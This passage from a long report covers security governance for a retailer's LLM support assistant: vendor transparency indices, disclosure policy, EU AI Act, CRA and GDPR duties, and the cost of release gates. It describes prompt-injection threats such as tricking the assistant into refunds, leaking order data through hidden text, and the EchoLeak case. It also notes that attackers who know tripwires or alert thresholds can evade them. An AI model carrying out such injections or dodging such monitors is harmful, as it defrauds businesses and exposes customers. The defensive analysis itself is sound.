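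The contract should also settle who pays. If the provider gave proper notice and the retailer never ran its tests, the retailer should answer for the disclosures. If the provider changed the model without telling anyone, it should bear at least part of the cost. A small retailer may not get these terms from a large provider, and would then have to rely on its nightly attack test and its power to switch tools off.

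### Decisions that come before the evidence

The Cloud Security Alliance expects builders to combine evidence from all their suppliers in one assurance report for customers, but a builder can pass on only the evidence it receives. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how much can be lost between supplier and customer.

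One framework divides the life of a language model system into 32 stages in four layers. A new stage begins when there is a material change in who could attack, what is exposed or how an attacker could reach it. Updates, for instance, have their own stage because they spread automatically, often without review. Responsibility passes from one party to another between layers.

| Layer | Stages | What passes to the next layer |
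|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | The data team gives the model developers records of the data's origins, consent documents and bias assessments |
| Model | 9 | The developers release the model with its technical documentation and any declarations that the law requires |
| Distribution | 5 | The deployer takes on human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Application | 12 | Users' feedback may return to the data layer, including feedback that an attacker wrote |

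Batzolis and colleagues consider the model's release the most consequential handoff, because gaps in documentation are very hard to fill afterwards. The deployer becomes responsible for how the system behaves but usually cannot see the choices the developers made.

They then sorted 33 provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. They judged that 10 of the 11 provisions for the data and model layers shape decisions, such as which data to use, and that all 22 provisions from the model's release onwards call for evidence, such as logs and documents. A company could therefore meet every later requirement while relying on early decisions that no outsider has verified.

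Batzolis and colleagues sorted legal and technical texts and did not count failures in real systems. They acknowledge that other analysts might sort some provisions differently, and a few of their choices are debatable. They class human oversight as evidence, although it also affects how a system works. They also describe the EU's duties for general-purpose models as evidence-producing, yet their table places two of these duties among the 11 early provisions, which suggests that at most nine of the 11 shape decisions. Neither correction would change the overall pattern.

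The pattern fits some of the retailer's threats better than others. The retailer could not tell from its logs that somebody had poisoned the email filter during training. For T1, however, the decision that mattered most was the retailer's own choice to give the assistant a refund tool. The retailer should record who approved that choice and why. In its report to the bookshops, it should also mark every statement about the model from the provider that it has not been able to check.

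### What vendors disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a builder can learn from public sources. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

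The scores behind the fall since 2024 are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Those four scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the average would have been about 49. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

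Developers tend to publish their evaluation results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluations. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters to the retailer because a model trained on the test attacks may look more resistant than it is.

There is less information about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025.

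| Public information | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety entries with no information | 135 of 240 (56%) |
| The same, for chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| The same, for browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| The same, for agents sold to businesses | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Agents with no internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with documented third-party testing | 3 of 30 |
| Agents with a safety evaluation of the agent itself, beyond the underlying model | 4 of 30 |

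Staufer and colleagues counted public documents and did not test the agents. A blank entry may mean the company never ran a test, or that it shares the results only with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

A good score for a company's model is weak evidence about its agents. IBM had the highest score in the model index, yet its watsonx agent product was one of four for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent. The bookshop chain should therefore ask the retailer for evidence about the assistant itself, including how to switch it off, even if the model behind it has excellent documentation.

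### How much to publish

CISA's Secure by Design guidance for software makers includes transparency and accountability among its principles. When vendors publish comparable results, buyers can choose a safer product and researchers can check the vendors' claims.

Hall and colleagues add that an attacker may find a flaw even if the vendor keeps quiet about it. Publication puts pressure on the vendor to repair the flaw and helps other designers avoid it. They trace the idea to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They concede that secrecy can make an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out the design, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection.

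OWASP advises organisations to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers, including by considering the risk before publishing technical articles and keeping such details out of the model's output. It also sees an advantage in choosing technology that attackers know less well. Organisations must weigh these measures against the need for transparency, according to OWASP.

Both positions allow some secrecy as an extra layer of protection, so they are closer than they first appear. They differ more on what to do in a doubtful case, and the evidence doesn't settle that. Hall and colleagues rely on decades of experience in computer security, but acknowledge that much of it has never been written down. OWASP supports its advice with examples but no data.

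The retailer can apply Kerckhoffs' idea to each detail by asking whether a control would still work if an attacker knew about it. The ownership check and the refund ceiling would, so the retailer loses little by describing them. The invented order used as a tripwire would fail, because an attacker who knew its number would avoid it. An attacker who knew exactly how many rejected refunds set off an alert could likewise stay below that number.

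Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise for details that are only temporarily dangerous. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, then publishes after the vendor has had time to repair it. This works less well for prompt injection than for a faulty PDF reader, because attackers can reword whatever the retailer blocks. The retailer could instead describe the kind of attack publicly and share the exact wording only with people who can use it for defence.

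| Detail | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|
| The refund ceiling and the ownership check | Anyone, at any time |
| Attack success rates and test conditions | The bookshops before each release; the public once a year |
| A newly discovered weakness | The provider at once; the bookshops as soon as they can do something about it; the public after the repair or after 90 days, whichever comes first |
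| The wording of a successful attack email | The provider and the auditor at once; nobody else while variants still work |
| The tripwire order and alert thresholds | The engineers who need them, and the auditor |

The 90-day limit exists because a vendor that controls the timing can always find a reason to wait. Under the limit, the public might learn of a weakness before the retailer has repaired it, in which case the retailer can switch off the affected feature before it publishes. Waiting for a repair can leave customers unable to protect themselves. A customer who knew of EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, for example, could at least have stopped using Copilot for confidential work.

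Writing separate versions for different readers also makes it easier to hide bad results from some of them. The retailer might tell its executives that T1 failed and tell the bookshops only that the assistant "meets our security standards". To prevent this, every version that mentions a threat should give the same result and date for it, and the auditor should compare the versions. The bookshops would then learn about the 24 undeserved refunds before they decide whether to enable the refund tool.

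## What do laws and standards require at each stage?

The bookshop chain and the auditor will want to know which of the retailer's practices are legal duties and which are its own choice. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though following one can help a company show that it complies with a law. Guidance such as NIST SP 800-218A is also voluntary and is not presented as proof of compliance. The dates below were correct in October 2026, and the examples assume that the retailer and the bookshops have customers in the European Union.

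Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The retailer is therefore the support assistant's provider, and the company that supplies the model is a provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's security duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

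The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed most of these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. A system already on the market by its group's date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether a new version of a hosted model would count.

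**Risk management.** Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a threat model. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, consider foreseeable misuse, take account of monitoring data and adopt measures in response. It covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the support assistant were high-risk, the analysis would include T2, because disclosing an order affects a customer's privacy. It might not include T1, because an undeserved refund only costs the retailer money, so a company that built its threat register from Article 9 alone could leave out fraud.

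**Testing.** Providers must test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. This closely resembles the T1 attack testing gate. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the provider chooses them. One provider could allow 10 successful attacks in 3,000 and another could allow 300, and both would have set a threshold in advance. A regulator could object to the higher limit but would have no official figure to compare it with.

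**Documentation and logs.** The provider's technical documentation must give authorities enough information to assess compliance. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extends this option to somewhat larger ones. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The retailer's plan to keep records of tool calls for a year would meet this minimum, but its plan to delete email text after 30 days might not if that text counts as part of the log.

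**Cybersecurity.** Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, although the last description fits it reasonably well.

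Article 15 sets neither a maximum attack success rate nor the number of attempts a test should allow. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but not resistance to attack. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists the strength of cybersecurity among the points that need a contextual assessment rather than a yes or no answer. This flexibility leaves a buyer unable to tell how secure a compliant system is. There is a case for it, however, because a success rate means little without the test conditions, and a number written into law would soon be out of date.

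Nolte et al.'s *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also finds shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards and benchmarks that could add detail. Article 15 refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", but a genuine customer who talks the support assistant into an undeserved refund is an authorised user, so the article may not cover that half of T1.

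**Monitoring.** After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. The guide *Article 72* explains that the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

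**Incident reports.** The provider must report serious incidents to the national authority. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidelines, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A leak of customers' addresses could count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, but a $100 refund would hardly qualify as serious harm to property.

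The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives three deadlines, all counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- The provider normally has 15 days.
- It has 10 days if someone has died.
- It has two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states.

The first report may be incomplete where speed requires it. The provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team should therefore save a copy of the failed version before it tries repairs. The reporting duty passes to the deployer if it cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

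The Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the starting date of the monitoring and reporting articles. They apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start later, so the articles probably cover few systems before December 2027.

### Why the support assistant is probably not high-risk

Answering emails about orders and issuing small refunds are not listed high-risk uses. The assistant is not a safety component either, because the Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, service efficiency or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health or safety.

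A new use could make the assistant high-risk even if the model stays the same. If the assistant started deciding which customers may pay in instalments, it might be assessing their credit. If managers used its logs to rate the employees who correct its drafts, that could count as an employment use. The retailer should add a question about high-risk uses to its design review and answer it before making such a change.

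The classification depends on an application's purpose and is a poor guide to its permissions. An assistant that could delete the order database would not be high-risk if its purpose was customer service. Those permissions matter more to a security team than the legal category.

Several duties apply to the assistant anyway:

- **Transparency.** According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. People who interact directly with an AI system must be told so unless it is obvious. The retailer might argue that its customers deal with the employee who sends each reply, but a line at the bottom of the email costs less than the argument.
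- **Marking.** Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The retailer should take legal advice on whether this covers drafts that an employee edits and sends.
- **Staff knowledge.** The retailer and the bookshops must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, the Act says explicitly that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.
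- **Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether the measures work. It also limits personal data to what is necessary, which makes it hard to justify real customer emails in the prompt when invented ones would do.

The GDPR is therefore the retailer's best legal reason to run the T2 tests today. It doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

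The retailer has less legal help with T3, the threat that the provider changes the model. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give application builders information about a model's capabilities and limits. But only the builder of a high-risk system can rely on Article 25, which requires a written agreement with its model supplier on the necessary information and technical access. The Omnibus makes a breach of that duty punishable by a fine. The retailer has to negotiate for notice of model changes as it would for any other contract term.

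### The Cyber Resilience Act and its deadlines

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the security of hardware and software products, with or without AI. It applies to products made available on the EU market that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but manufacturers have had to report certain events since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

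A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The manufacturer files once, through a single EU platform.

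The reporting duty also covers older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. However, manufacturers don't have to search them for problems they don't know about, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains.

The CRA probably doesn't cover the support assistant while the retailer runs it only for itself, because the retailer isn't supplying a product to anyone. It probably doesn't cover a service that the bookshops use entirely through a web browser either. But if the retailer sells the bookshops a draft-checking program that employees install and that depends on the retailer's servers, the program would be a product, and those servers could count as part of it.

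Suppose that program has the T5 flaw, so that hidden text can make a draft send customer details to an outside server. At 9:00 on a Monday, the retailer learns that an attacker has used the flaw to collect 200 addresses. It would face these deadlines:

| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without undue delay | The retailer | The bookshops | CRA and GDPR |
| 9:00 on Tuesday | The retailer | The national incident response team, through the EU platform: early warning | CRA |
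| 9:00 on Thursday | The retailer | The same team: full notification | CRA |
| 72 hours after the bookshops learn of it | The bookshops | The data protection authority, unless a risk to customers is unlikely | GDPR |
| Without undue delay | The bookshops | The affected customers, if the risk to them is high | GDPR |
| 14 days after a fix is available | The retailer | The national incident response team: final report | CRA |

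The person on call needs this table before an incident, because the first 24 hours may fall on a weekend. The AI Act's 15-day deadline would not apply, since the assistant isn't high-risk.

The CRA doesn't require a 24-hour early warning for a serious flaw that nobody has exploited. Microsoft said no attacker had exploited EchoLeak. A similar unexploited flaw in a product the CRA covers would therefore need no early warning, even though it could expose a customer's confidential files. The retailer's contract with the bookshops should require notice of such flaws as well.

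From December 2027, the CRA will also require products to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of a risk assessment. The rule makes sense for an outdated PDF reader, but it is less clear how it applies to prompt injection, which builders know about and nobody can fully fix. The most defensible approach is probably to document the limits enforced by ordinary code and the risk that remains.

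Complying with the CRA can also mean that a manufacturer doesn't have to prove cybersecurity compliance again under the AI Act. The Omnibus confirms that if a high-risk system falls within the CRA and meets its cybersecurity requirements, it counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided that the CRA declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

### Standards and guidance

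The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and it became the basis for ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on AI security. Batzolis and colleagues describe the standard as having five phases and 13 principles, from design to the end of a system's life. They regard it as high-level guidance that does not analyse security at each stage in detail.

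The UK code is unusually relevant to T3. It tells developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. It also suggests that they help companies running a system prepare for changes, for example by offering early access and fixed model versions. The retailer could write both points into its contract with the model provider.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The certificate covers the management system, not individual applications. A certified retailer could still have an assistant that fails T1, as long as the retailer managed and recorded the failure properly.

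NIST has two relevant projects. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its control overlays, proposed in August 2025, select and adapt security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents like the support assistant. Both have been developing quickly, so a team should check for the latest version before relying on either.

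| Document | Threat modelling | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI, and revisit them when settings change | Test security before release, preferably with independent testers | Document data, models and prompts; log system and user actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risks and impacts; the organisation chooses the method | Define and document how to verify and validate the system | Keep technical documentation and event logs |
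| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Identify and record threats | Use security tests and exercises to find improvements | Produce logs that support continuous monitoring |
| NIST control overlays | Draw on a catalogue that includes threat modelling by developers | The catalogue includes penetration testing | The catalogue includes detailed controls for audit records |

None of these documents sets a maximum attack success rate for an application like the support assistant. The first is probably the most useful to a small builder because it names AI attacks and is short. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense for a company whose customers ask for a certificate.

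Following any of them also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has commissioned and listed in its Official Journal for that purpose. A European standard without that listing is good evidence of careful work, but a regulator does not have to accept it.

### US state laws for frontier developers

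Laws such as Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A retailer that calls another company's model does no such training, so these laws should not apply to it. They may give the retailer more public information about its model provider, but that information mainly concerns catastrophic risks and will include little about refund fraud.

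Ordinary state laws still apply to the retailer, including those on consumer protection and data breaches. Breach laws often cover only certain combinations of data, such as a name with a payment card number. Some states may therefore not require the retailer to tell a customer that their name and delivery address have leaked, even though the customer would want to know.

### Duties by stage

Batzolis and colleagues note that neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 maps its requirements to particular stages of development, so a team has to do so itself. For the support assistant, the mapping might look like this.

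| Stage | Duty | Evidence | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AI Act: manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Threat register, with harm to customers marked | High-risk systems only, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Design | GDPR: use only necessary personal data and protect it | A reason for each kind of data in the prompt | Applies now |
| Build | AI Act: technical documentation and appropriate cybersecurity | Design records, AIBOM and T1 and T2 results | High-risk systems only, same dates |
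| Build | CRA: secure design and a list of software components | Risk assessment and the software part of the AIBOM | Products only, from 11 December 2027 |
| Deployment | AI Act: test against thresholds set in advance | Gate results, with the date of each threshold | High-risk systems only, same dates |
| Deployment | AI Act: transparency and support for staff knowledge | The notice in each email; training records | Applies now; older systems have until 2 December 2026 to mark generated text |
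| Operation | AI Act: logs, monitoring and reports of serious incidents | At least six months of logs; monitoring plan; incident reports | High-risk systems only, in practice from the same dates |
| Operation | CRA: report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | The time the retailer became aware, and each notification | Products only; applies now |
| Operation | GDPR: test security regularly and report breaches | T2 results and breach log | Applies now |
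| Retirement | GDPR: delete personal data that is no longer needed | Deletion records, including the provider's confirmation | Applies now |
| Retirement | CRA: continue to report exploited vulnerabilities that the manufacturer learns of | A monitored address for security reports | Products only; applies now |

Most of the evidence comes from work the retailer already does for security, so the extra work is mostly labelling it and keeping it long enough. The rows for high-risk systems don't apply yet, but they are worth keeping because a new use could make them apply.

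Each row needs an owner and the date somebody last checked the law. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August. A compliance plan written that spring would have had the wrong deadline for the high-risk duties on risk management, testing, documentation, logging and cybersecurity.

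## Does the combined approach reduce harm, and what does it cost?

To find out whether the combined approach prevents harm, researchers would need to compare two groups of similar AI applications, one with threat modelling, gates and measured reports and the other without. They would track incidents and costs in both groups over time.

Researchers would have to assign applications to the groups at random, because companies that expect attacks already have more defences. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought an attack was. A simple comparison could therefore find more incidents at the better-defended companies. As with escape rates, the researchers would also have to search for incidents equally hard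 in both groups.

The survey is academic, although one of its two lead researchers worked at a company, QuantPi. It predates most of today's agents and does not show how many organisations now test AI applications before release.

The study would also need far more applications than the retailer's 40. If 10% of applications without the approach have a serious incident in a year, and the approach halves that rate, the researchers would need about 435 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

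All the outcome studies below concern conventional software or networks, and none used randomly chosen groups. Any claim that the combined approach reduces harm from AI applications is therefore an inference.

### Microsoft's before-and-after counts

The case for Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) rests largely on counts of flaws in products from before and after its introduction. In a post from about spring 2004, Microsoft compared three products by their security bulletins, the notices that accompany its repairs. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gave a later count for Windows, and Microsoft (2005) counted the vulnerabilities themselves. Microsoft's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* compares two versions of Windows for personal computers.

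| What Microsoft compared | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bulletins in the first 320 days: Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Bulletins in the 15 months before and after a major update to SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Bulletins in the 21 months before and after a major update to Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Bulletins by March 2005: Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 62 | 24 | 61% |
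| Vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years: Windows Server 2003 and its predecessor | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| Vulnerabilities in the first year, fixed and unfixed: Windows XP and Windows Vista | 122 | 66 | 46% |

The fall in the first row is unlikely to be luck. By the same coin-toss calculation used for the retailer's escapes, the probability of a fall that large happening by chance is below 1 in 100,000. The Exchange result is weaker, because at most one of the eight bulletins would come after the update by chance about 3.5% of the time.

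For Windows Server 2003, the improvement shrinks from 78% to 61% and then 42% in later counts. People may have kept finding flaws that the SDL had missed. But a bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, so the counts are not directly comparable.

A bigger problem is that Microsoft changed many things at once. The 2004 post credits training, threat modelling, code review, penetration testing, automated scanning and a better compiler, among others, so nobody can tell how much threat modelling contributed. Microsoft also switched off more features by default. Lipner and Howard report that the web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component not installed by default.

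Bulletins for all Microsoft products also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, according to Naraine. The SDL may have caused some of that fall, but outsiders may also have been looking for flaws elsewhere. The SQL Server and Exchange rows compare each product's count with its own earlier count. People tend to find the easiest flaws first, so those counts might have dropped even without the SDL.

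Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, criticise the statistics that researchers, journalists and vendors draw from vulnerability databases. Such data can mislead badly. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), software packages with more good security practices had more reported vulnerabilities. This is probably because popular packages attract both careful maintainers and people who hunt for flaws, not because the practices cause vulnerabilities. The researchers wanted better controls for such factors.

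Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, although they concluded in the same paper that the SDL is effective. The cautious statement is better supported. The results probably transfer best to the ordinary code around a model, such as the refund tool. They are weak evidence about prompt injection, which code review cannot remove.

### Threat modelling in New York

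*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers, took up threat modelling. Twenty-five of its 67 employees took a one-hour class in Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, then spent an hour applying it to their own jobs. Each person identifies the asset that everything else depends on, works out what it needs to function, lists what could take those things away, and writes a plan to prevent that.

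The plans took 37 minutes each on average and contained 147 measures in total. Participants considered 33% of these measures new and another 31% improvements on existing ones. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

Cyber Command adopted eight new kinds of control from the plans, and the researchers measured the results of three after 120 days.

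| What employees had proposed | Result |
|---|---|
| A second login step, which Cyber Command tried on 80 accounts | It stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts |
| 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had monitored | Staff responded to 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial in which outsiders looked for flaws | Seventeen researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server |

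The 541 attempts are hard to interpret because nobody had counted attempts on those computers before. The lead engineer for the sensors said all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but that doesn't mean they would have. Some may have been repeat attempts on computers that were already infected.

The study also had no comparison group. Cyber Command absorbed the city's older cybersecurity division halfway through the study, and a new agency might have bought sensors and tightened login security anyway. Stevens and colleagues' best counterargument is that the organisation already followed the applicable standards but still had not taken these simple steps.

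For the retailer, the study supports the modest claim that two hours of threat modelling can get busy people to adopt protections they should already have had. It gives weaker support for the full process from threat modelling to reporting, because it did not test release gates and Cyber Command was not building an AI application.

### What the work might cost

Neither Microsoft nor the New York researchers give a full cost. Stevens and colleagues count two hours of training per person and say that organisations can get such results without new technology or staff, but they don't report what the 1,331 sensors cost. Lipner and Howard expect the SDL not to add unreasonable costs, but give no figure. The Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, says in its article *Defensible Safety and Security Programs in the AI Age* that repairs take 25% of developers' time, but cites no source.

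The retailer therefore has to make its own estimate, which might look like this for the support assistant.

| Work in the first year | Hours |
|---|---|
| Threat model and one later review | 40 |
| Building the gates and the test environment | 160 |
| Writing attacks and checking flagged drafts | 120 |
| Repairing what the tests find | 120 |
| Waivers, alerts and reports | 60 |
| **Total** | **500** |

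At $80 an hour, the work costs $40,000. If it prevents $10,000 of undeserved refunds (T1) a year, it must also prevent $30,000 in losses from disclosures of customers' orders (T2) to break even. If one serious disclosure would cost the retailer $300,000, the work would have to lower the yearly chance of one by ten percentage points. In later years, with the gates built and the work down to 250 hours, a reduction of just over three points would be enough.

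None of the outcome studies estimates that reduction, so the retailer has to guess the most important number in the calculation. The calculation also leaves out losses the retailer doesn't pay for, such as most of the harm to a customer whose new address reaches a violent former partner.

### Block, advise or limit the damage?

Some people would put most of the retailer's limited budget and effort into gates that block a release, because busy people ignore advice. In New York, five of the 25 participants had not made threat modelling part of their routine after 30 days, and four of them said they were too busy with urgent tasks. Chertoff Group compares a written policy to a speed limit sign, which drivers can ignore, and a compulsory check to a device that limits the car's speed. It adds that a fast security scan is worthless if a coding agent can skip it.

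Gates also stop good versions, as the rule of 300 clean runs often would. If this happens a few times just before a deadline, a team may stop trusting the gate.

The New York figures also support guidance, since the other 20 participants took up threat modelling voluntarily. In 2026, Microsoft argued for this approach in its "SDL for AI", which it presents as "a way of working, not a checklist". Microsoft argues that AI systems vary too much for a fixed list of requirements. It says engineers need examples of good work, reusable templates, automation, an explanation of why each measure reduces risk, and help that feels like "partnership (not policing)". SDL for AI covers topics including threat modelling, protection of an AI system's memory, agents' identities and permissions, and ways to shut a system down.

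Safe defaults are the most convincing part of this view because they protect people who never read the guidance. If the retailer's template for a new agent comes without permission to move money, even a hurried team starts from a safe position. But Microsoft's account has no outcome data, and Microsoft doesn't rely on guidance alone. In an earlier description of the SDL, Microsoft says it has a compliance engine that collects data from tools such as code scanners and triggers action when needed. In pilots with one scanner, CodeQL, teams resolved 92% of the action items in good time, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many they would have resolved anyway.

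Others would spend the money on limits and detection in the live application, because an attacker who adapts will eventually find something the tests missed. The refund ceiling applies whichever email gets through, and EchoLeak shows that an attack can get past several filters. In New York, two of the three measured benefits came from controls of this kind.

But it may take a gate to discover that somebody has left the ceiling at $1,000. Detection is also too late for T2, because nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it. And an alert only helps if someone acts on it, as OpenAI learned before the Hugging Face intrusion.

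The retailer needs some of each, but I would start with limits in code and safe defaults, because they keep working when people are busy. Blocking gates are most useful for checking that those limits work and for threats like T2, where the damage is permanent.

### When teams go around the gate

Chertoff Group claims that organisations are creating "fast lanes" for AI that explicitly bypass secure development. The claim comes from a summary of an April 2026 panel discussion, which mentions a backlash in "more than one organization" but gives no numbers. The firm also advises companies on security programmes. The claim is still plausible, because waiting three days for approval of a one-line change would give people a reason to avoid the process.

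If the claim is right, blocking gates could lose the most effectiveness. Suppose a gate stops 80% of serious flaws in the applications that go through it, while guidance prevents 50% in every application. The gate then stops more flaws only if fewer than 15 of the retailer's 40 applications bypass it. The real limit is probably lower, because the teams in the greatest hurry may well be the ones building agents with powerful tools.

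Guidance gives teams less reason to avoid the security gates, but a team in a fast lane may ignore the guidance too. Limits at run time work best if the application can't bypass them. A refund ceiling set at the payment company applies to every application that uses the retailer's account, including one that nobody reviewed. It would not cover an application whose team opened its own account.

This suggests putting the strictest gate at the point where an application receives a permission. A team could release an assistant with very little review if it only answered questions about opening hours. The assistant would get a live payment credential only after passing the T1 tests, so it could not issue refunds if the team skipped the gate.

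### Gates scaled to risk

Chertoff Group's own answer is to allow speed within limits, by matching the controls to the consequences. Where lives are at stake, the system has fixed rules that the AI cannot override. Where the law imposes duties, it has strong controls and human review. Where only efficiency is at stake, the AI has the most freedom.

These tiers don't fit the retailer very well. An undeserved refund doesn't endanger anyone and may not break any regulation, so T1 would fall in the efficiency tier. An agent that could pay $50,000 invoices might fall there too. The retailer would do better to sort changes by the worst loss they could cause.

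| Worst result | Example | Checks before release | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confusing email | New wording for the fixed notice at the bottom of each reply | Fixed-answer tests | 10 minutes |
| A loss that code caps | An edit to the refund rules in the prompt | Fixed-answer tests and T1 attack tests | Overnight |
| A loss that nobody can cap or undo | A new source of customer data | Design review, T1 and T2 attack tests, and a named approver | Three days |

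Suppose the team makes 50 changes a month. At worst, 40 could cause a confusing email, 8 a capped loss and 2 an irreversible loss. The waits would add up to 150 days if every change needed the full review, but to about 10 days with the tiers. That would remove most of the reason to bypass review in secret, although Chertoff Group gives no results from a company that has tried this.

The weak point is sorting changes by risk, because a team that wants to release soon has a reason to describe its change as low-risk. The pipeline should therefore assign the risk tier from what the change touches, such as a credential, a tool or a data source, and treat any change it can't classify as high-risk. Someone outside the team could also review a few of the low-risk changes each month to check that they were classified correctly.

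### Can AI tools cut the cost?

Chitraju and Pritom (2026), in *LLMs in DevSecOps*, mapped research on using language models for security work across software development. They included only 21 studies from 2024 to June 2026: five on testing, four each on coding and monitoring, three each on planning and review, and two on deployment.

The small numbers in the mapping partly reflect how its studies were selected. Its three planning studies do not include the evaluations of Auspex and AegisShield, for example. The mapping is a better guide to the quality of the evidence than to the amount. Most of its studies used benchmarks, open-source code or controlled environments.

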